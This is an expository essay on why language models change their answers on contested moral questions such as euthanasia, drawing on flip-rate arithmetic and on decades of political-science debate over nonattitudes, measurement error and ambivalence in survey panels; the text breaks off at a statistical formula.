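# Whether unstable model answers on contested issues reflect absent or ambivalent values

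## What does it mean when a model changes its answer on a contested issue?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give opposite answers when asked the same question twice. If the question is factual, at least one of the answers is wrong. On a contested issue, meaning one on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, it is less clear whether anything has gone wrong and, if so, what.

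Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" in ten separate conversations, requiring a yes or a no each time, and gets six yeses and four noes. These figures are invented, but the question is an example from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, where euthanasia was one of the topics on which the chat models tested were least consistent. From these replies alone, the researcher can't tell whether the model supports euthanasia, leans that way, is torn, or has no view at all.

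*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 680 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. In one, your terminally ill mother, who is in constant pain, asks you to help her end her life. Most models showed no firm preference on dilemmas like this, though some did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on some of the same dilemmas and found that the newer ones were more decisive, usually in favour of keeping the moral rule. Models therefore probably change their answers on such questions less often than they used to, but the changes that still occur need explaining.

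Changes in a model's answers are interesting because they bear on values. A value is at least a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or principles over others across many questions, though what else it requires is disputed. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on older social science to distinguish opinions from values in a similar way. An opinion evaluates one object, while a value applies to many and usually changes more slowly. We can ask about a model's values in this sense without deciding whether it has a mind. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), for instance, claims only that models choose as if they had rankings of the options.

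### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. As *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin et al., 2025) describes, the program running the model then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the reply has to be a bare yes or no, a single draw determines it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the program draws hundreds of tokens before the verdict, and an early one can change the course of the argument.

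A model has some overall probability, p, of answering yes to a question. Scherrer and colleagues define p as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that express that answer. Many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, so researchers often estimate p by asking the question repeatedly and calculating the share of yes answers.

Two stages of training determine these probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which includes arguments from many sides of contested issues. Post-training then uses examples, human ratings and written principles to turn this text predictor into an assistant. It can push p on a given question towards 0 or 1, or leave it in the middle.

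The last factor is temperature, which controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the lead of the more probable option. For a one-token choice between two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.55, the odds are about 1.22 to 1. A temperature of 0.2 raises those odds to the fifth power, making them about 2.7 to 1, so the model answers yes 73% of the time. A model that starts at 0.9 answers yes practically always at the same temperature.

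At temperature zero, the program takes the most probable token at each step. A model with a probability of 0.51 for yes should then answer yes ten times out of ten, just like a model with a probability of 0.99, although the first is almost evenly split. A trivial change in wording can reveal the split. For example, if a synonym lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, every yes becomes a no. Moore and colleagues asked each question once at temperature zero and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters as well as the answers. This let them distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that gives opposite answers with full confidence.

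A model can change its answer even at temperature zero. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 moral scenarios three times each. Three models ran at temperature zero and the other two at their providers' defaults, partly because Anthropic's interface does not allow zero when the model reasons at length. Verdicts varied across repeats on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. Some variation appeared even at temperature zero, probably because large hosted systems do not always carry out their arithmetic in the same order.

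### The flip rate

The flip rate is how often a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. If an identical prompt is used in two separate conversations, the first reply cannot influence the second. If the probability of a yes is p, the chance of a yes followed by a no is p(1 − p), and the chance of a no followed by a yes is (1 − p)p. These outcomes cannot both happen, so the chance of a flip is their sum, 2p(1 − p).

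This gives 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 1. The figure of 0.18 may be higher than one would guess. Most people would call nine yes answers in ten a clear preference, yet the answers would still differ in almost one pair of replies out of five. With independent draws on an identical prompt, the true flip rate between two answers can never exceed one half.

Ten runs are enough to notice that a model's answers are unstable, but too few to estimate the flip rate precisely. Ten replies make 45 pairs, and if six replies are yes and four are no, 24 of those pairs disagree. The observed flip rate is then 0.53, slightly above 0.5, the highest long-run rate that any value of p can produce.

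Sauter and Schirmer point out that an average probability near 0.5 over a set of dilemmas can come from many near-even choices or from a mixture of confident yeses and confident noes. The flip rate between single replies is about one half for near-even choices and about zero for confident ones, so one has to compute it for each question before averaging. Sauter and Schirmer use "flip rate" differently, for how often a change in the scenario reverses the model's majority answer, which can stay the same even when single replies flip constantly.

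### Kinds of flip

The clearest case is when a model changes its answer to an identical prompt, because only the random sampling differs. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five times per question at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the questions got inconsistent answers on a task of choosing an emoji to fit a tweet, while the models stayed highly consistent on mathematics. Choosing an emoji takes judgement, but hardly moral judgement. Newer models can be far more consistent at the same temperature. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), two of three models answered almost identically across ten runs, and the third was noticeably less stable. However, those models were playing survey respondents with given profiles, which may account for some of the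 consistency.

A second kind of flip appears when the tester rewords the question or reorders its options. Scherrer and colleagues tested for this by putting every dilemma in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the options. Rewording, chance or both can cause these flips. If p is the probability of yes under one wording and q under the other, the chance of a flip between them is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When both are 0.5, the chance of a flip is 0.5 even though the wording makes no difference. Subtracting the average flip rate within each wording leaves (p − q)², the amount that rewording adds. A shift from 0.9 to 0.6 adds only 0.09 to the 0.33 expected from chance. If p = 1 and q = 0, the model always answers yes to one wording and no to the other, so rewording accounts for every flip. Researchers can't separate the effect of rewording from chance unless they ask each paraphrase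 more than once.

Rewording also has to leave the question the same, and some changes that look small alter it. Sauter and Schirmer changed a dilemma about killing a gang leader to save hostages so that the hostages became "your family". Someone who then changes their answer may be responding to a consideration, a reason that would incline a respondent towards one side of an issue. If so, they are being sensitive to the case, and calling them inconsistent would require an argument that family ties ought to make no difference.

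Translating a question tests a model's consistency more severely than rewording it within one language. Moore and colleagues compared answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, keeping the country the same in each version, so a question about the United States, for example, was still about the United States in Japanese. They expected imperfect translation alone to cause some disagreement. A different answer in another language could therefore come from the translation, or from the different texts the model learned from in each language.

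The remaining kind of change comes after the user objects. The formula for independent draws no longer applies, since the first answer and the objection are now part of the text that the model continues. Evidence on contested issues is thin, and the nearest example concerns homeopathy. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) describes 75 occasions on which researchers asked one chatbot why it had not chosen the practitioner's remedy. The chatbot routinely revised its recommendation, either conceding that the other remedy was a strong contender or switching to it. In the same study, 6 of 12 repeated queries to the chatbots produced a different remedy without any objection, so some of the switching might have happened anyway. The study doesn't show whether a model gives way as easily on abortion or euthanasia. The content of the objection ought to make a difference,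 since a new argument, unlike mere displeasure, can be a good reason to change one's answer.

### Candidate explanations

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether people who change their survey answers lack opinions, were asked bad questions or are ambivalent. These are also possible explanations for why models change their answers, and there are a few others.

A model that changes its answer may have no value that bears on the question, and may answer because the format requires one. Survey researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a nonattitude. The change may instead be measurement error, which is variation caused by the question, its options or the test conditions while the opinion stays the same. For example, a model may favour whichever option is listed first.

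Ambivalence means holding real values that favour opposite answers to the same question. When asked about euthanasia, a model might value both relieving suffering and protecting life, and either value might determine a given answer. Uncertainty comes from lacking information and shrinks when someone supplies it. For example, answers about a proposed euthanasia law could vary because the question leaves out the law's safeguards. Indifference is a settled judgement that two options are equally good, so either answer will do.

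Finally, there is intrinsic randomness, the variation that remains when the preference is fixed and the question is sound. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) formalizes this by assuming one fixed ranking of seven moral principles and requiring the model's choice between any two of them to agree with the ranking with at least a minimum probability. A strict version sets the minimum at 0.9, which by the formula above allows a flip rate of up to 0.18 on any pair. The lenient version sets it at 0.5, which allows any flip rate up to the ceiling. How much flipping is compatible with a fixed preference therefore depends on a threshold the researcher must choose.

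More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and on a single question they can be impossible to tell apart. In the statistical model of Chawla and colleagues, a chooser sometimes picks at random and otherwise follows the scores it attaches to the options. Three different choosers would all have p = 0.5 and a flip rate of one half: one that always picks at random, one that never picks at random but scores both options equally, and one that switches between two opposed rankings, each half of the time, and always follows the active one. Only the last has anything like competing values.

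Asking a model to admit indecision may not help much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes moral dilemmas with an explicit option to flip a coin, which people chose often and models very rarely. It argues that indecision can signal unresolved moral conflict or uncertainty about how to weigh competing values, and should not be treated as noise. If models seldom express indecision even when given the option, a firm-sounding answer is weak evidence of a settled preference.

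### What depends on the explanation

Unstable answers raise doubts about whether a reported "model value" means anything. Researchers now routinely give opinion surveys to models and describe the results as a political leaning or a moral profile. Moore and colleagues assume that having a value requires consistency, so many of these descriptions would be premature where the answers flip. Zhang and colleagues are more permissive. They treat a model's values as a distribution of answers and look for a stable centre. On that view, a 60/40 split on euthanasia is a finding about the model. But if the split comes from nonattitudes or from the order of the options, it may reflect the questionnaire more than the model.

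Users have a more direct interest, because each normally sees only one of the answers a model could give. Two siblings asking about their dying parent could get opposite advice and never know it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) holds that a reliable moral adviser must give the same advice on the same issue, and calls consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement. That seems right when a model recommends a course of action, but it is less obvious when the model sets out both sides.

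The right fix also depends on why the answer changed. If the cause is measurement error, the test needs fixing and the model can stay as it is. If the cause is intrinsic randomness, little more is needed than a lower temperature or a majority vote over several samples. If the question left out information, it needs more detail. If the model is indifferent, there may be nothing to fix.

Absent values are harder to deal with, since more of the same training might not supply them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some people whose ratings guide post-training have no stable view of what they are rating. Their ratings would then be nonattitudes too, and the model would be learning from noise. The paper does not extend this to all ratings, many of which concern plain differences in quality, but the problem is probably worst on contested issues.

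In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found contradictions in three smaller models and concluded more generally that if a system cannot hold to its own commitments, aligning it with human values becomes "a moving target", and coherence has to come first. This is persuasive if the contradictions come from missing or badly learned values, but much less so if they come from ambivalence. Training an ambivalent model to always give the same verdict on euthanasia would make it more consistent by suppressing one of two values that many thoughtful people also hold, and a flip rate of zero would not show that loss.

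## When people change their answers, do they lack opinions or are the questions at fault?

Political scientists studied unstable answers long before chatbots existed. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same national sample of Americans the same questions about government policy. This kind of study is called a panel, and each round of interviews is a wave. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive waves, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He guessed that eighteen congressmen in twenty would have taken the same side both times, but he based this on their votes on bills because he had no repeated interviews with them.

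*Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute by Smith (1981), explains why Converse did not think people had simply changed their minds. The overall split of opinion on each question barely moved, so people switching one way would have had to cancel out almost exactly those switching the other way. Also, if people change their minds bit by bit, their answers should be less alike after four years than after two. The correlations between waves two years apart were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 0 means the earlier answer is no help in predicting the later one and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. The correlations over four years were typically just as high.

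Over the same years, the respondents' attachment to a political party was far steadier than their opinions on policy, and their answers about school desegregation were steadier than those about foreign aid, so they were not careless about everything. The interviewers also told people, in the wording that Smith quotes, that they didn't expect everyone to have a view on all of these matters, and that anyone without one should just say so. The people whose answers were unstable had chosen to give an opinion anyway.

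### The black-and-white model

Converse looked for a pattern of behaviour that would keep the correlations from fading with time. One possibility, which he dismissed as nonsense, was that some people deliberately switch sides at every interview. The only other simple possibility was a population of two extreme groups. One group has a firm opinion on the issue and never changes it. The other has no opinion and picks answers more or less at random, to oblige the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are nonattitudes. He called this the "black and white" model because it allows for no one in between.

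In an invented sample of 100 respondents, 54 have a fixed opinion, divided evenly between the two sides, and 46 answer by tossing a fair coin at every interview. Between the first two interviews, none of the 54 switch sides and half of the 46 do, so the flip rate is 23%. The other 77 people give the same answer twice, but 23 of them are coin-tossers who happened to repeat themselves.

The model also predicts no correlation between the second and third answers of the 23 people who switched, because all of them are coin-tossers. Among the other 77, the 54 with opinions repeat their answer and the rest toss again, which gives a correlation of 54/77, or about 0.70. For the whole sample, the correlation is 0.54 between any two waves, however far apart, because people with opinions never change their answers and each toss is independent. This is why the correlation over four years could be the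 same as the correlation over two.

Converse first tried the model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, which also had the least stable answers. The question was whether private businessmen, rather than the government, should be left "to handle" matters such as housing and electric power. People with an ideological view on this were unlikely to give it up, and little had happened in those years to make them. Many others found the subject too remote to have a view on. The model implied correlations of zero among the switchers and 0.47 among everyone else, and the actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

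The other questions fitted less well, with correlations such as 0.07 and 0.35 where the model predicts zero and 0.47. Converse thought that a small "third force" of people had genuinely changed their minds on those issues, though he admitted he had no decisive test of this. He concluded that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. On power and housing, he estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions.

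He also responded to those who blamed the wording. He looked at how people answered the standard questions on a subject, such as race, that they had brought up unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalties. He argued that if a question works well for people who care about the issue, the question can't be the only problem.

### Blaming the questions

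Converse's critics agreed with him that few people had really changed their minds, but they disputed what caused the rest of the variation in answers. In 1974 John Pierce and Douglas Rose, whose argument Smith reviews, held that most people have a stable attitude and that their answers vary around it. They argued that mood and circumstances affect answers, and that neither the question nor the respondent is precise enough to pin down how strongly the person feels. They also showed that fair coin flips would have produced a different spread of answers from the one in the panel. Converse replied that answers can be random without being equally likely, as with a biased coin.

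Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. He built a statistical model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories, applied it to Converse's data, and concluded that vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He thought this mattered a great deal, because if voters have no real opinions then "democratic theory loses its starting point". Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, reanalyzed the panel and also rejected the black-and-white model, at least if taken literally.

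The power and housing question looks like a poor basis for a theory of public opinion. Smith points out that it covers two subjects at once and that "to handle" could mean almost anything. He imagines a mild liberal of the 1950s who wants private power companies under a strong public regulator, and private housing except for the poor. This person could strongly agree with the statement one day because he mostly favours private ownership, and strongly disagree the next because it leaves out the safeguards he cares about. His opinion would be the same on both days, so the change in his answer would be measurement error.

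Better questions seem to help. Erikson (1978) noted in *Response to the Page-Sears Memorandum on Issue Voting* that the Michigan surveys had moved from agree/disagree statements to a choice between two stated alternatives, and that better measures of people's positions produce stronger correlations.

Still, the critics seldom said what was wrong with a particular question or how to fix it. Smith also objects that Pierce and Rose assumed real attitudes are stable, so any variation in the answers counted as noise. And some instability can't come from the wording. A panel survey in the 1970s asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer". Ratings of Edward Kennedy correlated at 0.72 over two years, while ratings of Henry Jackson, a much less famous senator, correlated at only 0.45. The question was identical apart from the name. It seems likely that many people had no settled feeling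 about Jackson. Some may really have changed their minds about him, but it is hard to see why they would have done so that much more often than about Kennedy.

### The three-wave correction

Much of the case for stable opinions rests on a piece of algebra. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people's opinions, and the rest is error. Suppose that reliability is the same in every wave and that the errors in one wave have nothing to do with those in another. The correlation between two waves is then the reliability, R, multiplied by the stability, meaning the correlation between people's true opinions at those two times. Call the stability s from the first wave to the second and t from the second to the third. If changes in the two intervals are unrelated, the stability over the whole period is s × t, and the three observed correlations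 are:

r12 = R × s

r23 = R × t

r13 = R × s × t

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except the reliability:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4, and the stability is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. On this reading, nobody's opinion has moved relative to anyone else's in four years, and 60% of the variation in the answers is error. If the four-year correlation were 0.2 and the other two were still 0.4, the reliability would be 0.8 and the stability over each interval would be 0.5, which would indicate real change.

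The sociologist David Heise published this method in 1969. Erikson used it along with a variant that lets reliability differ between waves. With the variant, he estimated that the stability of true opinions on the panel's issues averaged 0.84 over four years. That is very high for answers that looked close to random, but he pointed out that at this rate of change the correlation would fall to 0.25 over thirty-two years.

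But the formula can't show that people have opinions. Forty people with fixed opinions and sixty who answer by tossing a coin would also produce correlations of 0.4 throughout, and the formula would again return perfect stability and a lot of error. In a way this is right, because a coin-tosser's chance of saying yes never changes. Erikson remarked that "non-attitude" is technically the wrong word, since everyone has some average position. In his version of the model for power and housing, people with no opinion gave a "pro" answer 58.6% of the time, and that figure counts as their true attitude, though most people would expect an attitude to be more than a fixed chance of giving a particular answer.

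Converse's test has the same weakness in reverse. If all 100 invented respondents had firm opinions, half on each side, but the question was so vague that each expressed their opinion correctly only 87% of the time, the flip rate would be 23%. The correlation between the second and third waves would be zero among the people who switched and 0.70 among those who did not. The black-and-white model gave the same figures, but this population has no coin-tossers.

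The zero, though surprising, is what we should expect if each person's probability of saying yes stays at p, as with repeated draws from a model. A switch from yes to no is then exactly as likely as one from no to yes, so knowing which way a person switched gives no information about p or the third answer. The near-perfect fit on power and housing was good evidence that hardly anyone had changed their mind, but it could not show whether the people who switched had no opinion or had one that the question measured badly.

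A fourth interview would help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose someone has answered yes, no and yes. If the black-and-white model is right, this person is answering at random and has a 50% chance of saying yes again. If everyone has an opinion that comes through 87% of the time, the chance is about 77%. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, cite work of this kind on four-wave panels and say that it fits Converse's side better than the measurement-error side. This kind of test is easier with language models. People remember earlier interviews and lose patience, but a researcher can put a question to a model hundreds of times in separate conversations. That is enough to distinguish a model that answers at random from one that gives the same answer 87% of the time, but it doesn't explain why a model would answer at random.

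The correction can also give impossible results with real data. If the two-year correlations are 0.40 and the four-year correlation is 0.42, the estimated stability is 1.05, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Smith counted impossible values in 6 of the 36 calculations in one analysis of the Michigan data, and in 16 of 32 in another set of surveys. Some of the assumptions must be wrong in these cases, and presumably they are also wrong in some cases where the result stays below 1. The method also counts any temporary change as error caused by the question, even when the change is real, as when someone sours on welfare spending after a bad week and then returns to their earlier view.

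### Does education make answers steadier?

Correlations between waves can't settle the matter, so both sides asked whose answers are unstable. If vague wording causes the instability, it should affect everyone who answers the question, but if the cause is missing opinions, people with more education and more interest in politics should give steadier answers. Achen found no such relationship in the Michigan panel for education, political interest or several other traits. Erikson found none either, and his estimates of random error were, if anything, slightly larger for the politically sophisticated. Smith repeated the analysis and reached essentially the same conclusion.

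The weak link between education and stable answers was probably the strongest evidence against nonattitudes, because less educated people were the ones expected to lack real opinions. Converse later conceded that education had only a trifling effect, though he still found that party activists gave steadier answers than other people.

His own theory could partly explain this. He had argued that different issues engage different people, so one person may have firm views on race and none on foreign aid while a neighbour has the reverse. General education would then be a poor guide to who has an opinion on which issue. Erikson replied that this could explain his results only if interest in one issue were unrelated both to interest in other issues and to political sophistication, which he plainly found hard to believe. Yet Smith describes telephone panels run by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser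 in which people who considered an issue important gave steadier answers on it, while education had an inconsistent effect.

Other studies disagree about whether politically sophisticated or educated people give more reliable answers. Norpoth and Lodge (1985), in *The Difference between Attitudes and Nonattitudes in the Mass Public*, surveyed 184 adults on Long Island, New York, and found more reliable answers in the politically sophisticated half of the sample. They took this as support for nonattitudes but did not rule out faulty questions. A panel in suburban New Haven that Smith reviews found no significant advantage for college-educated people.

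### Averaging many questions

In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the case for measurement error by averaging people's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as economic policy. The averages were much more stable over time than the single answers. We would expect this if each answer is a real opinion plus a random error, because errors on different questions partly cancel. If opinion and error contribute equally to the variation in a single answer, its reliability is 0.5. Averaging four such answers cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the reliability to 1 / 1.25, or 0.8.

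Freeder and colleagues reproduced the effect in an American panel from 1972 and 1976. The average correlation between waves was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for four combined. But they object that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including people answering without a real opinion.

Adding questions together can raise the correlation between survey waves even when all the instability comes from missing opinions. In a simple example, everyone leans left or right on economics. On each issue, a person has a 40% chance of having a lasting opinion, which always follows that lean, and otherwise answers by coin toss in each wave. The correlation between waves is 0.40 for a single question and 0.59 for four questions added together.

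In this example, averaging picks up the lean. The lean is worth knowing because a value is supposed to show up across many questions, and someone can have a lasting concern for equality without having an opinion on a particular housing bill. But finding a lean doesn't mean that the answer on the housing bill reflected an opinion about that bill.

Freeder and colleagues then tried a better way of identifying people with opinions, by checking whether respondents could say which of two presidential candidates or parties stood further to the left on each issue. In the 1972–76 panel, general political knowledge made only a modest difference to stability, with correlations between waves of 0.57 in the least informed fifth of the sample and 0.67 in the best informed. Knowing where the candidates stood made a much larger difference. The correlation was only 0.36, even after averaging, among people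 who placed the candidates wrongly on all four issues, and 0.88 among those who placed them correctly on all four. Across six four-question scales from the United States and Britain, the average correlations for these two groups were 0.34 and 0.82.

The same person also tended to give steadier answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions, so differences in age, education or care in filling in the survey can't fully explain the pattern. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability comes from the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

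People who know what the parties disagree about probably also understand the questions better, since a vague question about guaranteed jobs is clearer to someone who has heard the argument. In that case, the problem is the match between question and respondent, rather than either one alone. Stable answers also call for caution, because they came mainly from people who agreed with their own party, and some of them may simply have adopted its position. On easily grasped issues such as abortion, even respondents who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views, so their answers weren't simply random.

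### Opinions about laws that do not exist

The clearest evidence that people give answers without having opinions comes from questions on which nobody could have one. Smith reviews several such experiments. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious law, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion.

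However, these answers were often less random than coin tosses. One of the obscure laws was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have guessed from the name that it was meant to curb inflation, which they opposed, so they supported it. Although they had no attitude to the law itself, their dislike of inflation would probably have led them to give the same answer a year later. A stable answer can therefore reflect a nonattitude to the question's actual subject.

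"Don't know" responses also suggest that some people answer without having an opinion. When interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an option, the share of people choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, a large American survey, the share of respondents who did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative was 4.7% when the interviewer did not mention the option and 22.4% when the interviewer did. Apparently, about one person in six would have given a position only because the format seemed to call for one.

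If those people had been answering at random, their answers should have weakened the associations between this question and related ones. In the same experiment, including them did lower the associations with seven of eight related questions, but only by an average of 0.025. Other experiments had mixed results. Some of the people who choose "don't know" when it is offered must have at least a leaning.

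Not everyone who declines to take a side lacks an opinion. In the Michigan survey of 1956, about a third of the responses that took no side were "not sure, it depends", and about 60% were "no opinion". The two groups differed considerably. On power and housing in 1958, 23% of the undecided had a college education, compared with 4% of those with no opinion. The black-and-white model treats both groups as having nonattitudes, so it mixes people who have never thought about an issue with people who may have thought about it a good deal.

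### Between no opinion and a firm one

Smith's main objection to the whole debate is that attitudes and nonattitudes form a continuum. People at one end don't understand the question and guess. Others understand it but either don't care or form a view on the spot that honestly reflects their reaction. Some have a weak or confused opinion from before the interview, and people at the far end have a firm, considered position. The continuum has no obvious point where an answer stops being a nonattitude, and Converse's descriptions, which range from "meaningless opinions" to "capricious constructions", don't identify one.

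The panel data fit a continuum from random answers to firm opinions better than two separate groups. If the people who switched sides on power and housing had answered at random, their answers would have had no connection with their views on other domestic issues. Smith found a weak connection, averaging 0.09 in 1956 and 0.13 in 1958 on a measure where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The averages for people whose answers stayed the same were 0.45 and 0.41. Answers from people who had given no opinion in 1956 but answered in both later waves were not completely random either. The association between their two answers was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for those who had taken a side from the start. Smith concludes that missing opinions, faulty questions and short-lived changes of mind all contribute, in proportions that differ between questions.

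*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) criticizes both explanations. In a 1980 panel, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to two typical questions when asked again six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman thought it was too extreme to conclude that people lacked opinions on ordinary issues. Attributing the changes to measurement error explained little, because the supposed error made up half or more of the variation in typical answers and nobody had said what it consisted of. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

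In a 1964 footnote, Converse considered a similar possibility, that a person might find a question deeply meaningful but be so evenly torn that they could answer either way at each interview. He rejected this for the question on power and housing because it would mean that one group was perfectly torn, another had no doubts at all, and nobody leaned 60% or 80% to one side. But this assumes that the public really did fall into two such groups, which three waves of interviews can't establish. He conceded that on the other issues, people might be spread across every degree of leaning.

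## Do conflicting values make people's answers unstable?

Zaller and Feldman built their model around people who have reasons to answer either way, a group Converse had set aside. They took the idea partly from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people at length about equality for a 1981 book. One of them, Vincent Sartori, had opinions on both sides of whether the government should guarantee everyone an income, and he couldn't decide. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

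### How a mix of reasons becomes an answer

Zaller and Feldman assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are on their mind at the time. They also assume that chance partly determines which ones come to mind, though people are somewhat more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

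Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue, and only one comes to mind at each interview. This person gives the liberal answer 80% of the time, so the flip rate, 2p(1 − p), is 0.32. If three considerations come to mind and the person goes with the majority, the chance of a liberal answer rises to about 0.90 and the flip rate falls to about 0.19. With five considerations, the flip rate is about 0.11. But for someone who is evenly split, the flip rate stays at 0.5 whether one consideration comes to mind or five.

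Zaller and Feldman's model predicts that people's answers will vary around a stable average, as Achen and Erikson found in the panel data. The model does not assume that each person has a single true attitude that the question measures badly.

Their model also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure was 73%. If everyone had a fixed opinion about communist reporters, this 36-point gap would have to be measurement error. According to Zaller and Feldman, many people could see a case for both answers, and the earlier question made the case for admitting the reporters easier to recall.

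### The reasons people gave

Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot survey for the American National Election Studies to find out what was on people's minds. Interviewers asked 457 people in May and 360 in June about government job guarantees, aid to black Americans, and the level of government services. Some respondents, chosen at random, answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The rest discussed the question's main ideas before answering.

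Trained coders noted which side each remark favoured. Zaller and Feldman counted people as having mixed considerations if, over the two interviews, they made remarks on both sides, said the choice was difficult, or made a single remark that acknowledged both sides. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of those who explained their answers afterwards had mixed considerations, as did about 75% of those who had to think first. The lower figures are probably too low, because people who have just given an answer mostly mention the reasons for it. The higher figure could be too high, because the interviewers had asked those respondents about each side of the issue in turn.

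People with mixed considerations changed their answers more often. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer a month later 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly divided did so 50% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, but there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue. The difference was smaller among those who had to think first, at 73% to 88% against 54% to 63%. Under the model, people with wholly consistent considerations should never change their answer. Zaller and Feldman attribute the shortfall mostly to coding errors, since coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks.

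However, mixed remarks within one interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted the government to spend more because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. Either interview alone would have suggested a firm opinion. People like this teacher don't notice that they are torn, so they can't report it.

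Zaller and Feldman also expected thinking first to make answers steadier, because people would recall more of their considerations, but it did not. Among the people who knew least about politics, the correlation between the two answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for those who thought first and 0.68 for the others. The comparison was flawed because interviewers explicitly offered only the second group a way to decline the question. In that group, 38% of the least informed gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who thought first, and the people who dropped out probably had the least stable views. Still, thinking first may really have failed to steady people's answers. In experiments, the psychologist Timothy Wilson found that asking people for their reasons makes their stated attitudes less reliable, perhaps because they focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and overlook their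 feelings.

### Mixed reasons and no opinion

One woman opposed job guarantees in May and supported them in June. Her considerations were much the same both times. She believed in the work ethic, but she also thought the government had a duty to people who needed help or lacked opportunities. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she may have chosen her answer at random. If so, her answers to this question would look exactly like those of someone with no opinion.

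The difference should show up when the question changes. If the guarantee covered only people too ill to work, the work ethic would no longer count against it, and she would presumably support it every time. Someone who had never thought about the subject might still answer at random. When respondents gave their reasons before answering, the balance of those reasons correlated with their answers at about 0.40 on average. The correlation was about 0.70 when they gave their reasons afterwards, but some respondents may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

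Zaller and Feldman agree with Converse that most people have no ready-made opinion on anything as specific as a typical survey question. But they disagree with him about what this means, because they see each of a person's contradictory reactions as a genuine feeling.

But a consideration doesn't necessarily come from a value. Irritation with government red tape might come from a lasting belief in limited government or from one frustrating visit to the tax office. Zaller and Feldman's interviews show how common mixed considerations are, but two interviews a month apart can't show how many of those considerations come from values.

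### Would more information settle the matter?

People may also see points on both sides because they don't know enough to choose. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, separated this kind of uncertainty from ambivalence with a statistical model called a heteroskedastic probit. An ordinary probit model estimates how likely each person is to say yes and assumes that the random part of the answer is equally large for everyone. The heteroskedastic version lets it vary from person to person:

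P(yes) = Φ(Xb / exp(Zg))

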